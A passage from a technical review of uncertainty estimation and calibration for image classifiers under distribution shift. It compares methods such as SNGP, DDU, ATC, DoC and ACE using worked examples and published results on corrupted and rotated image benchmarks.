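which is smallest when the network's sensitivity to its input is 1. A network can satisfy the penalty and still ignore a shift, however. In the earlier example with a number u for shape and a number v for blur, a network that outputs u has the gradient (1, 0). Its length is exactly 1, so the penalty is zero although the network ignores blur completely.

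Spectral normalization limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, and the method scales the matrix down until this norm is at most a chosen limit c. On its own, this sets an upper bound on stretching but no lower bound. For example, a matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has a spectral norm of 2. If c is 1, the method divides the matrix by 2, which leaves factors of 1 and 0.25, so lengths in the second direction shrink to a quarter instead of a half.

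The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and L is below 1, then

(1 − L) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With L = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart are still at least 5 apart after one block, but after 16 blocks the guaranteed distance is only 0.00015. If L is 1 or more, there is no guarantee. Postels and colleagues chose limits of 6 or 7 for the methods they tested because these gave the lowest validation loss, so only experiments can show whether those methods protect against collapse at these limits.

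Both techniques also depend on the measure of distance between images, which is usually the difference between their pixels. If a handwritten 1 moves sideways by the width of its stroke, its bright pixels no longer overlap with the old ones. The pixel distance between the two images is then as large as between two unrelated digits that don't overlap.

### Features that preserve information

Other methods make the network keep information about the image without requiring a choice of distance. MIR, an earlier method by Postels and others, adds a decoder that is trained to reconstruct the image from the features. The training loss combines the classification error with the reconstruction error, so discarding details of the image increases the loss.

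This works only for details that vary in the training set. If all the training photographs are sharp, the decoder can reconstruct them without information about blur, so the features may still ignore blur. Invertible networks avoid this problem because the layers before the final classification step cannot discard information, but invertibility restricts the network's design and can make training unstable.

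### From features to an uncertainty score

SNGP combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process as the last layer. The process gives each image a set of logits and a variance s², which grows as its features move away from those of the training images. A common approximation then divides the logits by

sqrt(1 + m · s²)

where m is a constant. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image. With m = 30, an image with a variance of 0.1 gets a temperature of 2.

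SNGP uses the Dempster–Shafer measure, K / (K + Σ exp(z_k)), as its uncertainty score, where K is the number of classes and z_k is the logit for class k. Unlike softmax, this score depends on the absolute size of the logits. It is 0.04 for the logits (4, 2, 1) and 0.44 for the smaller logits (0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

DUQ keeps a centre for each class, which is a running average of the features of that class's training images. An image's value for class k is exp(−d_k² / 2ℓ²), where d_k is the distance from the image's features to the class's centre and ℓ sets the scale. These values don't have to add up to 1, so an image far from every centre gets a value near zero for every class.

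DDU and MIR wait until training is finished, then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. DDU's score is the negative log-density of the best-fitting class, and MIR's is the negative log-density of all the classes combined. Postels and colleagues measured how long these methods took per CIFAR-10 image:

| Method | Constraint on features | Uncertainty score | Training (ms) | Inference (ms) |
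|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | none | entropy of the probabilities | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| SNGP | spectral normalization | Dempster–Shafer measure | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DUQ | gradient penalty | distance to nearest centre | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| DDU | spectral normalization | density of one class | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | reconstruction | density of all classes | 1.34 | 0.55 |

Ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout took 5.17 ms, so a single-pass method is faster at test time. However, DUQ took over three times as long to train as the ordinary network.

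### Error ranking on corrupted photographs

Most earlier studies had tested these methods on detecting out-of-distribution images. Postels and colleagues tested whether the methods also assign higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to correct ones under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on the corrupted versions of both datasets. The AUROC and rAULC below are pooled over all severities and averaged over the corruptions. All results are means of five training runs.

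For dropout and a ten-member ensemble, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures how much the predictions disagree. The main text describes the network as a ResNet-50, but the appendix lists a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-100-C |
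|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.623 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.514 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.339 |

SNGP is the only one of the four that clearly improves on softmax entropy. It closes a little under half of the gap in rAULC between softmax and the ensemble on CIFAR-10-C, and about a quarter on CIFAR-100-C. DDU is far behind softmax even though the two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images. The density methods also did worse when Postels and colleagues plotted each severity separately, so pooling the severities does not explain the pattern.

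DUQ was tested without its gradient penalty, because a penalty weight of 0 gave the lowest validation loss. The tested version therefore used class centres with no constraint on distances, so its result is not a fair test of the penalty. It failed to train on CIFAR-100 because the centres became too noisy with a hundred classes and few images in each.

The experiment measured only ranking. SNGP produces probabilities, but Postels and colleagues did not report its ECE, so these results do not show whether its confidence gap grows more slowly under corruption.

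### Street scenes

They also applied some of the methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Cityscapes-C contains street photographs with the usual corruptions. For CARLA-C, they trained the networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then lowered the sun step by step to just below the horizon or increased the rain.

| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | rAULC, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, CARLA-C | rAULC, CARLA-C |
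|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

In the results of Postels and colleagues, SNGP has no advantage over softmax entropy on CARLA-C, although they write that SNGP consistently outperforms it, including on this dataset. Softmax has an rAULC of 0.818, compared with 0.813 for SNGP, and its AUROC is also slightly higher. These differences are too small to call softmax better. Softmax has the highest rAULC of all the methods on CARLA-C, and the ensemble has the highest AUROC.

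Poor segmentation does not explain DDU's negative rAULC on CARLA-C, since DDU's accuracy on unshifted scenes was close to that of the other methods.

Softmax does well on average but badly in some cases. In one scene with the sun below the horizon, every network shown labelled most of the sky as a building. Softmax was the most confident in this wrong label, while SNGP, MIR and dropout gave the area higher uncertainty.

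### Regularization strength and rotated digits

If constraints on the features improve uncertainty, stronger constraints should improve it further, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small network of three hidden layers. They trained it on upright digits at many regularization strengths, then tested it on digits turned from 0° to 180° in steps of 20° and calculated rAULC over all ten angles together. The table gives the correlation between the regularization setting and rAULC:

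| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values, so MIR's 0.96 means a stronger reconstruction term almost always came with a higher rAULC. The Pearson value is lower because the relationship is not linear.

The signs for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret. Both methods use a limit c on the spectral norm, and a smaller c means stronger regularization. If the correlations use c itself, stronger regularization made the ranking worse for SNGP (0.61) and better for DDU (−0.43). If Postels and colleagues reversed the scale before computing the correlations, the opposite is true for both methods. The table is labelled "regularization strength" but does not specify whether they reversed the scale.

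DUQ has no such ambiguity, since a larger penalty weight is a stronger constraint. Ranking was clearly worse with stronger regularization, which fits the choice of a zero weight. The paper concludes that distance constraints do not correlate strongly with ranking quality, which understates the result for DUQ.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The paper describes the network only as a multilayer perceptron and doesn't mention residual connections, without which spectral normalization provides no lower bound on distances. A score can also raise the pooled rAULC just by detecting rotation, so a stronger reconstruction term may have made MIR better at detecting rotated digits without making it better at finding the errors at any one angle.

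### Detecting unfamiliar images and ranking errors

Postels and colleagues also tested how well the CIFAR-10 networks separated ordinary test images from two datasets with other classes, SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-100. The first two columns give AUROC for this task, and the last repeats the error ranking under corruption:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.829 |
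| Ensemble of ten | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.833 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.706 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.697 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.614 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.441 |

DCU, another density method, first trains the network to recognize different altered versions of the same image, which helps the network keep information. DCU was by far the best detector but ranked errors no better than softmax entropy. MIR beat dropout at detection on both datasets but was clearly worse at ranking errors.

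This is possible because detection does not depend on the network's predictions. Replacing every prediction with a random class would not change how well a density score separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but the score would no longer indicate which predictions were correct.

A small example shows how a density score can get the order of errors wrong. Suppose each image has a single feature. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and 4:

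| Feature | Chance of a correct prediction | Density of the best-fitting class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| −3 | nearly 1 | 0.0044 |

An image at 2 lies exactly between the classes, so either class is equally likely. An image at −3 is unusual for the first class but almost certainly belongs to it, because it lies on the side away from the second class. DDU rates the image at −3 as more uncertain because its density is 12 times lower. The same score would correctly flag an image of a house number whose feature was −8, where softmax confidence would be nearly 100%. Postels and colleagues similarly explain that features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

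They also suggest that the density describes features under one fixed set of weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about the weights, which ensembles capture. That may contribute, but it cannot be the whole reason, because ordinary softmax also uses fixed weights and ranks errors better than DDU.

DDU's detection results vary a lot between studies. Rashid and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. On noise images scaled up 10,000 times, DDU accepted none, while a standard network accepted nearly all. On more realistic sets, networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 38% of unfamiliar images with DDU and 51% without it, but networks trained on MNIST accepted 48% with DDU and only 11% without it. Rashid and colleagues fitted DDU's distributions to the features of the standard network, apparently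 without spectral normalization, so these results may understate how well DDU can perform.

### A kernel method on rotated digits

Kotelevskii and colleagues combine density with ambiguity. Their method, NUQ, looks up the training images whose features are closest to those of the test image and estimates the probability η of a class as the weighted share of these neighbours that belong to it. With two classes, the estimate has a standard error of about

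τ = sqrt(η(1 − η) / n)

where n is the effective number of neighbours, which is proportional to the density of training images around the test image. This is the same formula as for the sampling error of accuracy in a bin. The total uncertainty is then

min(η, 1 − η) + 2 · sqrt(2/π) · τ

The two terms correspond to the lowest possible risk and the excess risk described earlier. If η is 0.9 and there are 100 effective neighbours, the total is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With only 4 neighbours, it is 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34.

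In the example with one feature, the second term is large at 2, where η(1 − η) is 0.25, and almost zero at −3. NUQ would therefore rank these two images correctly. Its weakness is that η(1 − η) is zero whenever all the neighbours share a label, so the formula gives zero uncertainty even if the neighbours are few and far away.

Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on upright MNIST digits and tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by random angles between 30° and 45°. They sorted the digits by uncertainty and plotted accuracy as they included more of them. NUQ, using only the second term, ranked errors clearly better than DDU and about as well as an ensemble. Because the range of angles is narrow, this result depends less on detecting rotation than results pooled over 0° to 180° do.

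Another test on the same network measured how well each method separated these rotated digits from house numbers, converted to grey and shrunk to the size of MNIST digits. DDU and NUQ were both nearly perfect, with curves that looked almost identical, while the ensemble did worse. DDU therefore matched NUQ at detecting the house numbers but fell behind it at ranking errors on the rotated digits. The curves cover only a mild shift, so they do not show how far NUQ's advantage at ranking errors extends to larger angles.

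### An extra class for unfamiliar images

PreLoad, the method of Rashid and colleagues, adds one more class to the network to represent unfamiliar images. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights:

z_extra = Σ w_j · f_j² + b, with every w_j > 0

As the features grow, the extra class's logit eventually exceeds the ordinary ones because it depends on the squares of the features. If an ordinary logit is 2f and the extra one is 0.1f², they are 10 and 2.5 at f = 5, equal at f = 20, and 80 and 160 at f = 40. Rashid and colleagues prove that this prevents the ordinary classes from reaching a confidence arbitrarily close to 1 on images scaled up without limit. The network also learns the extra class from 300,000 unrelated images, either from the start of training or by fine-tuning a trained network.

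On MNIST digits rotated by more than 30°, the fine-tuned version of PreLoad had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE, computed with 15 bins) of the methods compared. On CIFAR-10-C, it ranked behind outlier exposure, an older method that trains the network to give every class equal probability on unrelated images.

The unrelated training images are a more likely cause of the result on rotated digits than the theorem, which does not explain it because rotation barely changes the size of an image's pixel vector. The runner-up on rotated MNIST, a fine-tuned variant of outlier exposure, also uses unrelated images but has no squared logit. Rashid and colleagues did not compare PreLoad with dropout or ensembles, so it is unclear whether it would match them.

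An extra class can also cause a network to lose correct predictions under shift. A tilted 4 is still a 4, but the network might assign it to the extra class when it would otherwise have classified it correctly. A plain extra class, without the squares, had one of the largest increases in ECE as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted.

### A second pass to check the first

ZigZag needs two forward passes, so it takes a little more compute than the other methods but far less than an ensemble. The second pass receives the network's first answer as an extra input, and the distance between the two outputs is the uncertainty score. Durasov and colleagues report results on par with ensembles. On validation images from MNIST and CIFAR, the correlation between this distance and the network's actual loss was above 0.9. Those images were not shifted, so a wrong answer was the main thing that could make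 the combination of image and answer unlike those in the training data.

A 4 rotated by 60° is unfamiliar to the network, so it forms an unusual combination with the correct label as well as with a wrong one, and the distance between the two outputs may be large in both cases. An upside-down 6 can produce a small distance for a wrong answer. If the network first predicts 9, the second pass receives an image that looks like a 9 together with the label 9. That combination appeared thousands of times in training, so the two outputs will probably agree.

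## Estimating and correcting the gap without labels from the shifted data

Expected calibration error, the Brier score and rAULC all require the true label of every test image. A hospital that has just changed its scanner has thousands of new images and the classifier's predictions for them, but no labels until a physician reviews the scans. It usually also has labelled images from the old scanner, called clean images here. Several methods use both sets to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new images. The estimated confidence gap is the mean confidence on those images minus the estimated accuracy. Other methods correct the confidences directly. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the shift that the hospital cannot confirm from unlabelled images alone.

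### Identical images with different labels

Suppose a network receives a thousand images that look like 9s and classifies them all as 9, with a confidence of 0.98. Its accuracy is 100% if the images are upright 9s and 0% if they are upside-down 6s. The images and the network's outputs are the same in both cases, so a method that doesn't use labels must give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in at least one of them.

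Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that knowing the exact joint distribution of clean images and labels, and the exact distribution of shifted images, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the shifted images. Determining it also requires assumptions about the shift that fix the probability of each label for each shifted image.

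Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that every kind of shifted image also occurs among the clean ones. Another is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the images within each class look the same as before. The two can give different answers for the same images. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a shadow appears on the scans of 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A classifier that calls a patient ill whenever there is a shadow is right 75% of the time. At a second clinic, shadows appear on 50% of the scans instead of 35%:

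1. Under covariate shift, a shadow means the same as before. About 86% of patients with a shadow are ill and 69% of those without one are healthy, so the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 0.692 = 77.5%.
2. Under label shift, the extra shadows come from extra ill patients. For half the scans to have a shadow, 80% of the patients must be ill, so the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%.

The unlabelled scans fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with normal distributions in place of shadows, to show that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift.

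### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, one can estimate the new accuracy from the clean images by giving more weight to those that have become more common:

estimated accuracy = average of w(x) · correct(x) over the clean images, with w(x) = P_shifted(x) / P_clean(x)

In the earlier camera example, the share of sharp photographs fell from 95% to 20% and the share of blurred ones rose from 5% to 80%. The weights are therefore 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21 for sharp photographs and 0.80/0.05 = 16 for blurred ones. The weighted average is 0.196 + 0.400 = 0.596, which is the true accuracy after the shift.

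The estimate is much less reliable with real samples. Among 1,000 labelled clean photographs, only about 50 are blurred, but they carry 80% of the total weight. The weighted average is then roughly as precise as an ordinary average over 78 photographs. Dong and colleagues criticize importance weighting for this instability, which gets worse as the weights grow. One also has to estimate the weights, which is hard for images with thousands of pixels.

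Rotated digits cause a more basic problem. If no upright digit looks like a 4 turned by 60°, P_clean(x) is zero for that image and there is no labelled image to weight. If 70% of the rotated digits resemble no upright digit, the clean labels provide no information about accuracy on that 70%, so the overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 70 points wide.

Garg and colleagues tested a version that weights images by their confidence instead of their pixels. Clean and shifted images overlap much more in confidence than in pixels, but this version assumes accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. In the camera example, all the photographs have a confidence of 0.956, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 95.6%. If the assumption held, a calibrated network would stay calibrated and there would be no gap to detect.

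Corrections based on importance weighting have the same weakness. In tests by Dong and colleagues, TransCal, a weighted form of temperature scaling, left a LeNet with an ECE of 63.7% on photographed house numbers, slightly higher than with no correction.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate of accuracy on the shifted images is the network's mean confidence on them. For the ten predictions used to illustrate ECE, this estimate is 83.6%, while the true accuracy is 50%. The method works for a calibrated network, but it cannot be used to detect miscalibration because the estimated gap between confidence and accuracy is always zero.

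Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC). *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) gives its simplest form as

estimated accuracy = clean accuracy − (clean mean confidence − shifted mean confidence)

Suppose the network behind the ten predictions has an accuracy of 0.985 and a mean confidence of 0.99 on upright digits. Its mean confidence falls by 0.154 to 0.836 on the shifted data, so the estimated accuracy is 0.985 − 0.154 = 0.831. This is hardly better than using the shifted mean confidence itself as the estimate, because the formula only subtracts the clean confidence gap of 0.005 from it. The simple form therefore corrects for overconfidence already present on clean images, but it assumes that the shift leaves the gap unchanged.

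A second form fits a line relating the fall in accuracy to the fall in confidence, using other shifts for which labels exist, such as artificial corruptions. If accuracy fell twice as much as confidence under those shifts, the estimated accuracy on the rotated digits would be 0.985 − 2 × 0.154 = 0.677. The fitted form can detect a growing gap as long as the new shift follows roughly the same line.

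Guillory and colleagues fitted such lines on corrupted ImageNet photographs. They then tested 12 network designs on natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames:

| Estimate of accuracy | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Same accuracy as on clean images | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| DoC, simple form | 7.2 |
| DoC, fitted line | 5.0 |

The error depends a lot on which shifts are used to fit the line. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers, the error was 38.9 points with a line fitted to corruptions and 29.3 points with one fitted to natural shifts. DoC did worse than average confidence on two kinds of blur.

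The same tests also measured shift by the Fréchet distance between the features of two image sets. This method matched DoC on new corruptions, with an error of 3.9 points for both, but on natural shifts its error was larger than that of average confidence. Another estimator measures how well rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees can be predicted from the network's features. Its error on corruptions was 9.3 points, compared with 7.6 for average confidence.

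A single correction can also fail when the mix of predicted classes changes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calculates the gap on clean data separately for each predicted class and subtracts it from the confidence of predictions of that class. Suppose a network is overconfident by 0.20 when it predicts a rare disease and calibrated otherwise. If the disease makes up 5% of its predictions on clean scans, the overall gap is only 0.01. If that share rises to 50% on new scans, the class-specific method subtracts 0.10 from the mean confidence, while simple DoC still subtracts 0.01. The class-specific method still assumes that each class's gap is the same on the new scans as on the clean ones.

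### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidences:

1. On labelled clean images, find the threshold at which the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. With an accuracy of 98.5%, it is the confidence that 98.5% of the clean predictions exceed.
2. On the shifted images, take the share of predictions above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

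If the threshold from the clean data is 0.90, five of the ten predictions exceed it, and the estimate of 50% is correct. If the threshold is 0.78, seven exceed it, and the estimate is 70%. Because the threshold depends only on the clean images, one cannot tell from the ten predictions which estimate to trust.

ATC estimates accuracy correctly when the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it. At a threshold of 0.90, there are two of each. At 0.78, there are three wrong predictions above and one correct prediction below, so the estimate is 20 points too high. The first step ensures that the two numbers match on clean images, but they may not match after a shift.

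Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other estimators, including one that trains two networks separately and takes the share of images on which they disagree as the error rate. The table gives average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling on clean images:

| Test images | Average confidence | DoC, simple form | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
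| ImageNet-C | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Other digit sets (trained on MNIST) | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Average confidence and simple DoC are nearly equal because temperature scaling has already removed most of the gap on clean images. ATC is clearly the best of the four here, but its error is still large on Living-17, where the test images come from the same 17 classes as the training images but show different subtypes.

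The ATC paper also proves that the method is accurate in a simple two-class problem where the shift changes only how often a misleading feature agrees with the true class. ATC overestimates accuracy if the shift also removes the images in which the useful feature is strongest. Rotating digits might well have a similar effect, though the paper does not test this.

### Foundation models as an outside reference

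All these estimators depend on networks trained for the task, so they can fail if those networks are confidently wrong in the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a foundation model, a network trained on very large and varied data. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP or the similar model SigLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes:

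1. Choose a temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities on the unlabelled test images as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. For each image, average the two lists of probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the products. The sum is high if the classifier is confident and CLIP agrees with it.
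4. Turn these scores into an estimate of accuracy with a threshold from clean images, as in ATC.

Suppose the classifier gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). The score is 0.75 if CLIP gives (0.7, 0.3) and 0.61 if CLIP gives (0.3, 0.7). ATC would treat both cases the same because it uses only the classifier's 0.9.

FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points over 18 test settings and was the best method in six of them. The average error was 8.5 points for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence and 6.7 for COTT, the best earlier method. With SigLIP, FRAP's average error was 7.3 points, or 5.7 with a fixed temperature instead of the one from step 1.

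CLIP accounts for only part of this result. When the experimenters replaced CLIP's outputs with random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. FRAP did poorly on shifted digits, with an error of 12.4 points for a network trained on MNIST. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the foundation model's performance on the images limits the method.

The digit results conflict with those of Garg and colleagues. Here average confidence was off by 2.0 points and ATC by 10.3, while Garg and colleagues found errors of 14.8 and 2.4 points, respectively. The experiments here used a small convolutional network, while Garg and colleagues used a fully connected one. FRAP's tests also included networks from several stages of training. Whatever the cause, an estimator that worked on one digit classifier may fail on another.

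A small labelled sample is a useful comparison for methods that use no labels. If a classifier is right about half the time, its accuracy on n randomly chosen images differs from its true accuracy by about 0.4/√n on average. Labelling 38 images therefore gives an average error of about 6.5 points, the same as FRAP, and labelling 90 gives about 4.2, close to ATC's error on CIFAR-10-C. This estimate needs no assumption about the shift, and one can calculate its margin of error.

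### Noisy validation images and mixed calibrators

An accuracy estimate also suggests a correction: choose the temperature that makes the mean confidence equal to the estimated accuracy. If the estimate is right, this closes the confidence gap, although opposite errors at different confidence levels may remain. The published corrections mostly take other routes. They all start from labelled clean images but differ in what else they need:

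| Correction | Additional images | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy validation images | none | one calibrator for all test sets |
| ACE | unlabelled shifted images | one calibrator per test set |
| DAC | training images | confidence of each image |
| EBS | a few unrelated images | confidence of each image |
| Expectation consistency loss | unlabelled shifted images | the network itself |

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) adds Gaussian noise of random strength to each validation image, keeps the label, and then fits temperature scaling or another calibrator as usual. This assumes that noise affects confidence and accuracy in much the same way as the real shift does. In the paper's own tests, fitting on the noisy images lowered every calibrator's ECE, averaged over all test scenarios and levels of shift.

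The drawback is that the calibrator expects a shift even when there is none. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, found that noisy images made calibration worse on clean ImageNet photographs. Their own method, ACE, adapts to the test set by mixing two calibrators. It fits the first on all the clean validation images. It fits the second on a deliberately hard selection, with all the misclassified images but only a tenth as many correctly classified ones, so that accuracy is about 9%. The weight of the first calibrator is

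α = mean confidence on the test set / mean confidence on the clean images

and the second receives 1 − α. Suppose the fitted temperatures are 1.25 and 5, and the mean confidence falls from 0.80 on clean images to 0.60 on the test set. Then α is 0.75. ACE multiplies the logits by 0.75/1.25 + 0.25/5 = 0.65, which is the same as using a temperature of about 1.54.

Zou and colleagues tested both methods on a 152-layer ResNet. They combined each one with Spline, a calibrator that fits a smooth curve from the network's outputs to calibrated probabilities. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected for the ImageNet classes. The table gives ECE:

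| Test set | No correction | Spline | Spline, noisy images | Spline, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, top images | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 17.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Noisy images greatly improved calibration on renditions and sketches but worsened it on ordinary photographs. ACE avoided that harm, but it depends on mean confidence falling under shift. In the camera example, mean confidence is 0.956 both before and after the shift, so α is 1 and ACE changes nothing, even though the gap has grown to +0.36.

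### A separate temperature for each image

*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) introduced density-aware calibration (DAC), which gives images a higher temperature, and therefore lower confidence, the farther they are from the training data. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, DAC measures how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours at several layers of the network. Using several layers helps if blur or rotation still affects the features at an early layer but not at the last one. DAC needs no shifted images, but it assumes that the classifier tends to be more overconfident on images farther from the training data.

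In the original paper, DAC's benefit depends on the calibrator it is combined with. In one comparison, apparently of log losses, adding DAC to temperature scaling improved the result for 9 of 12 networks, mostly by less than 0.03. Adding it to a form of isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, worsened the result for 9 of the 12.

Energy-based scaling (EBS), by Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, sets the temperature from the logits alone. It uses the energy

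F = −log Σ exp(z_k)

The energy is −4.17 for the logits (4, 2, 1) and −1.34 for the weaker logits (0.4, 0.2, 0.1). Energy ranks images in the same order as the Dempster–Shafer measure that SNGP uses.

To fit the method, Kim and Kwon took labelled clean images and added some images of unrelated things, such as 100 house numbers for CIFAR-10. Every prediction on an unrelated image counts as wrong. They fitted one normal distribution to the energies of the correct predictions and another to those of the wrong ones. The temperature of a new image is then

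T(x) = T − θ₁ · P_correct(F) + θ₂ · P_wrong(F)

where T is the ordinary fitted temperature, P_correct and P_wrong are the densities of the two distributions at the image's energy, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted weights. Energies typical of wrong predictions raise the temperature. The method assumes that errors under a new shift have energies like those of errors on clean and unrelated images.

On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet had an average ECE of 9.3% with temperature scaling and 4.5% with EBS, across clean images and all five severities of corruption. On ImageNet the gain was small, from 5.5% to 4.9%. The size of EBS's advantage over other methods is uncertain because the baseline results vary between the paper's comparisons. For a VGG19 on CIFAR-10, Spline has an average ECE of 7.8% in one table and 15.1% in another. The second table leaves out clean images, but that alone cannot explain the difference.

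Combining EBS with DAC lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 11.9% to 9.0% but raised it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. EBS has an advantage over ordinary calibrators because it uses unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images to simpler calibrators and concluded that methods designed for shift are not necessarily much better than those calibrators.

### Retraining with unlabelled shifted images

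The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues changes the network instead of rescaling its outputs. It builds on their condition that calibration carries over if the average chance of a correct prediction, r(x), is the same for clean and shifted images at each confidence level. Since r(x) is unknown, they estimate it with an extra output layer, trained on clean labels while the layers below it stay fixed. The loss is

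loss = Σ (share of shifted images in bin b) · |average r on clean images in b − average r on shifted images in b|

If the extra layer estimates r at 0.8 for the clean images in a bin and 0.5 for the shifted ones, and the bin holds a fifth of the shifted images, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the loss. Training minimizes this term together with the usual classification loss, and so pushes the network to give the two groups different confidences. The method needs unlabelled images from the new source during training, so the network has to be trained again for each different source.

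It also assumes covariate shift, and it estimates r(x) on shifted images with a layer trained only on labels from clean images. If the features of a tilted 4 match those of an upright 9, this layer will overestimate r(x) for the tilted 4, and the error will not show up in the loss.

For each test, Dong and colleagues trained networks on two sets of digits and used the third as the shifted data. These are the ECEs for LeNet:

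| Shifted data | No correction | Temperature scaling | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3% | 27.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| USPS | 22.9% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| SVHN | 61.9% | 61.3% | 52.4% | 21.5% |

PseudoCal, an earlier method, blends pairs of unlabelled shifted images to create artificial data for calibration. It did almost as well as the new loss on the two handwritten sets but failed on the house numbers. With the new loss, the two larger networks still had an ECE of 37% to 38% on the house numbers. When Dong and colleagues calibrated the LeNet with labelled house numbers, its ECE fell to 1.0%.

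## Newer architectures, pretrained models and natural shifts

The image networks in the 2019 benchmark were convolutional designs such as LeNet and ResNet, which Ovadia and colleagues trained from scratch on each dataset. Newer classifiers often have a different design, and many are pretrained on millions of other images. Several have a lower ECE under shift than older models. Part of this improvement is real, but part arises because the newer models are underconfident on ordinary images, so a shift that pushes them towards overconfidence brings their confidence closer to their accuracy.

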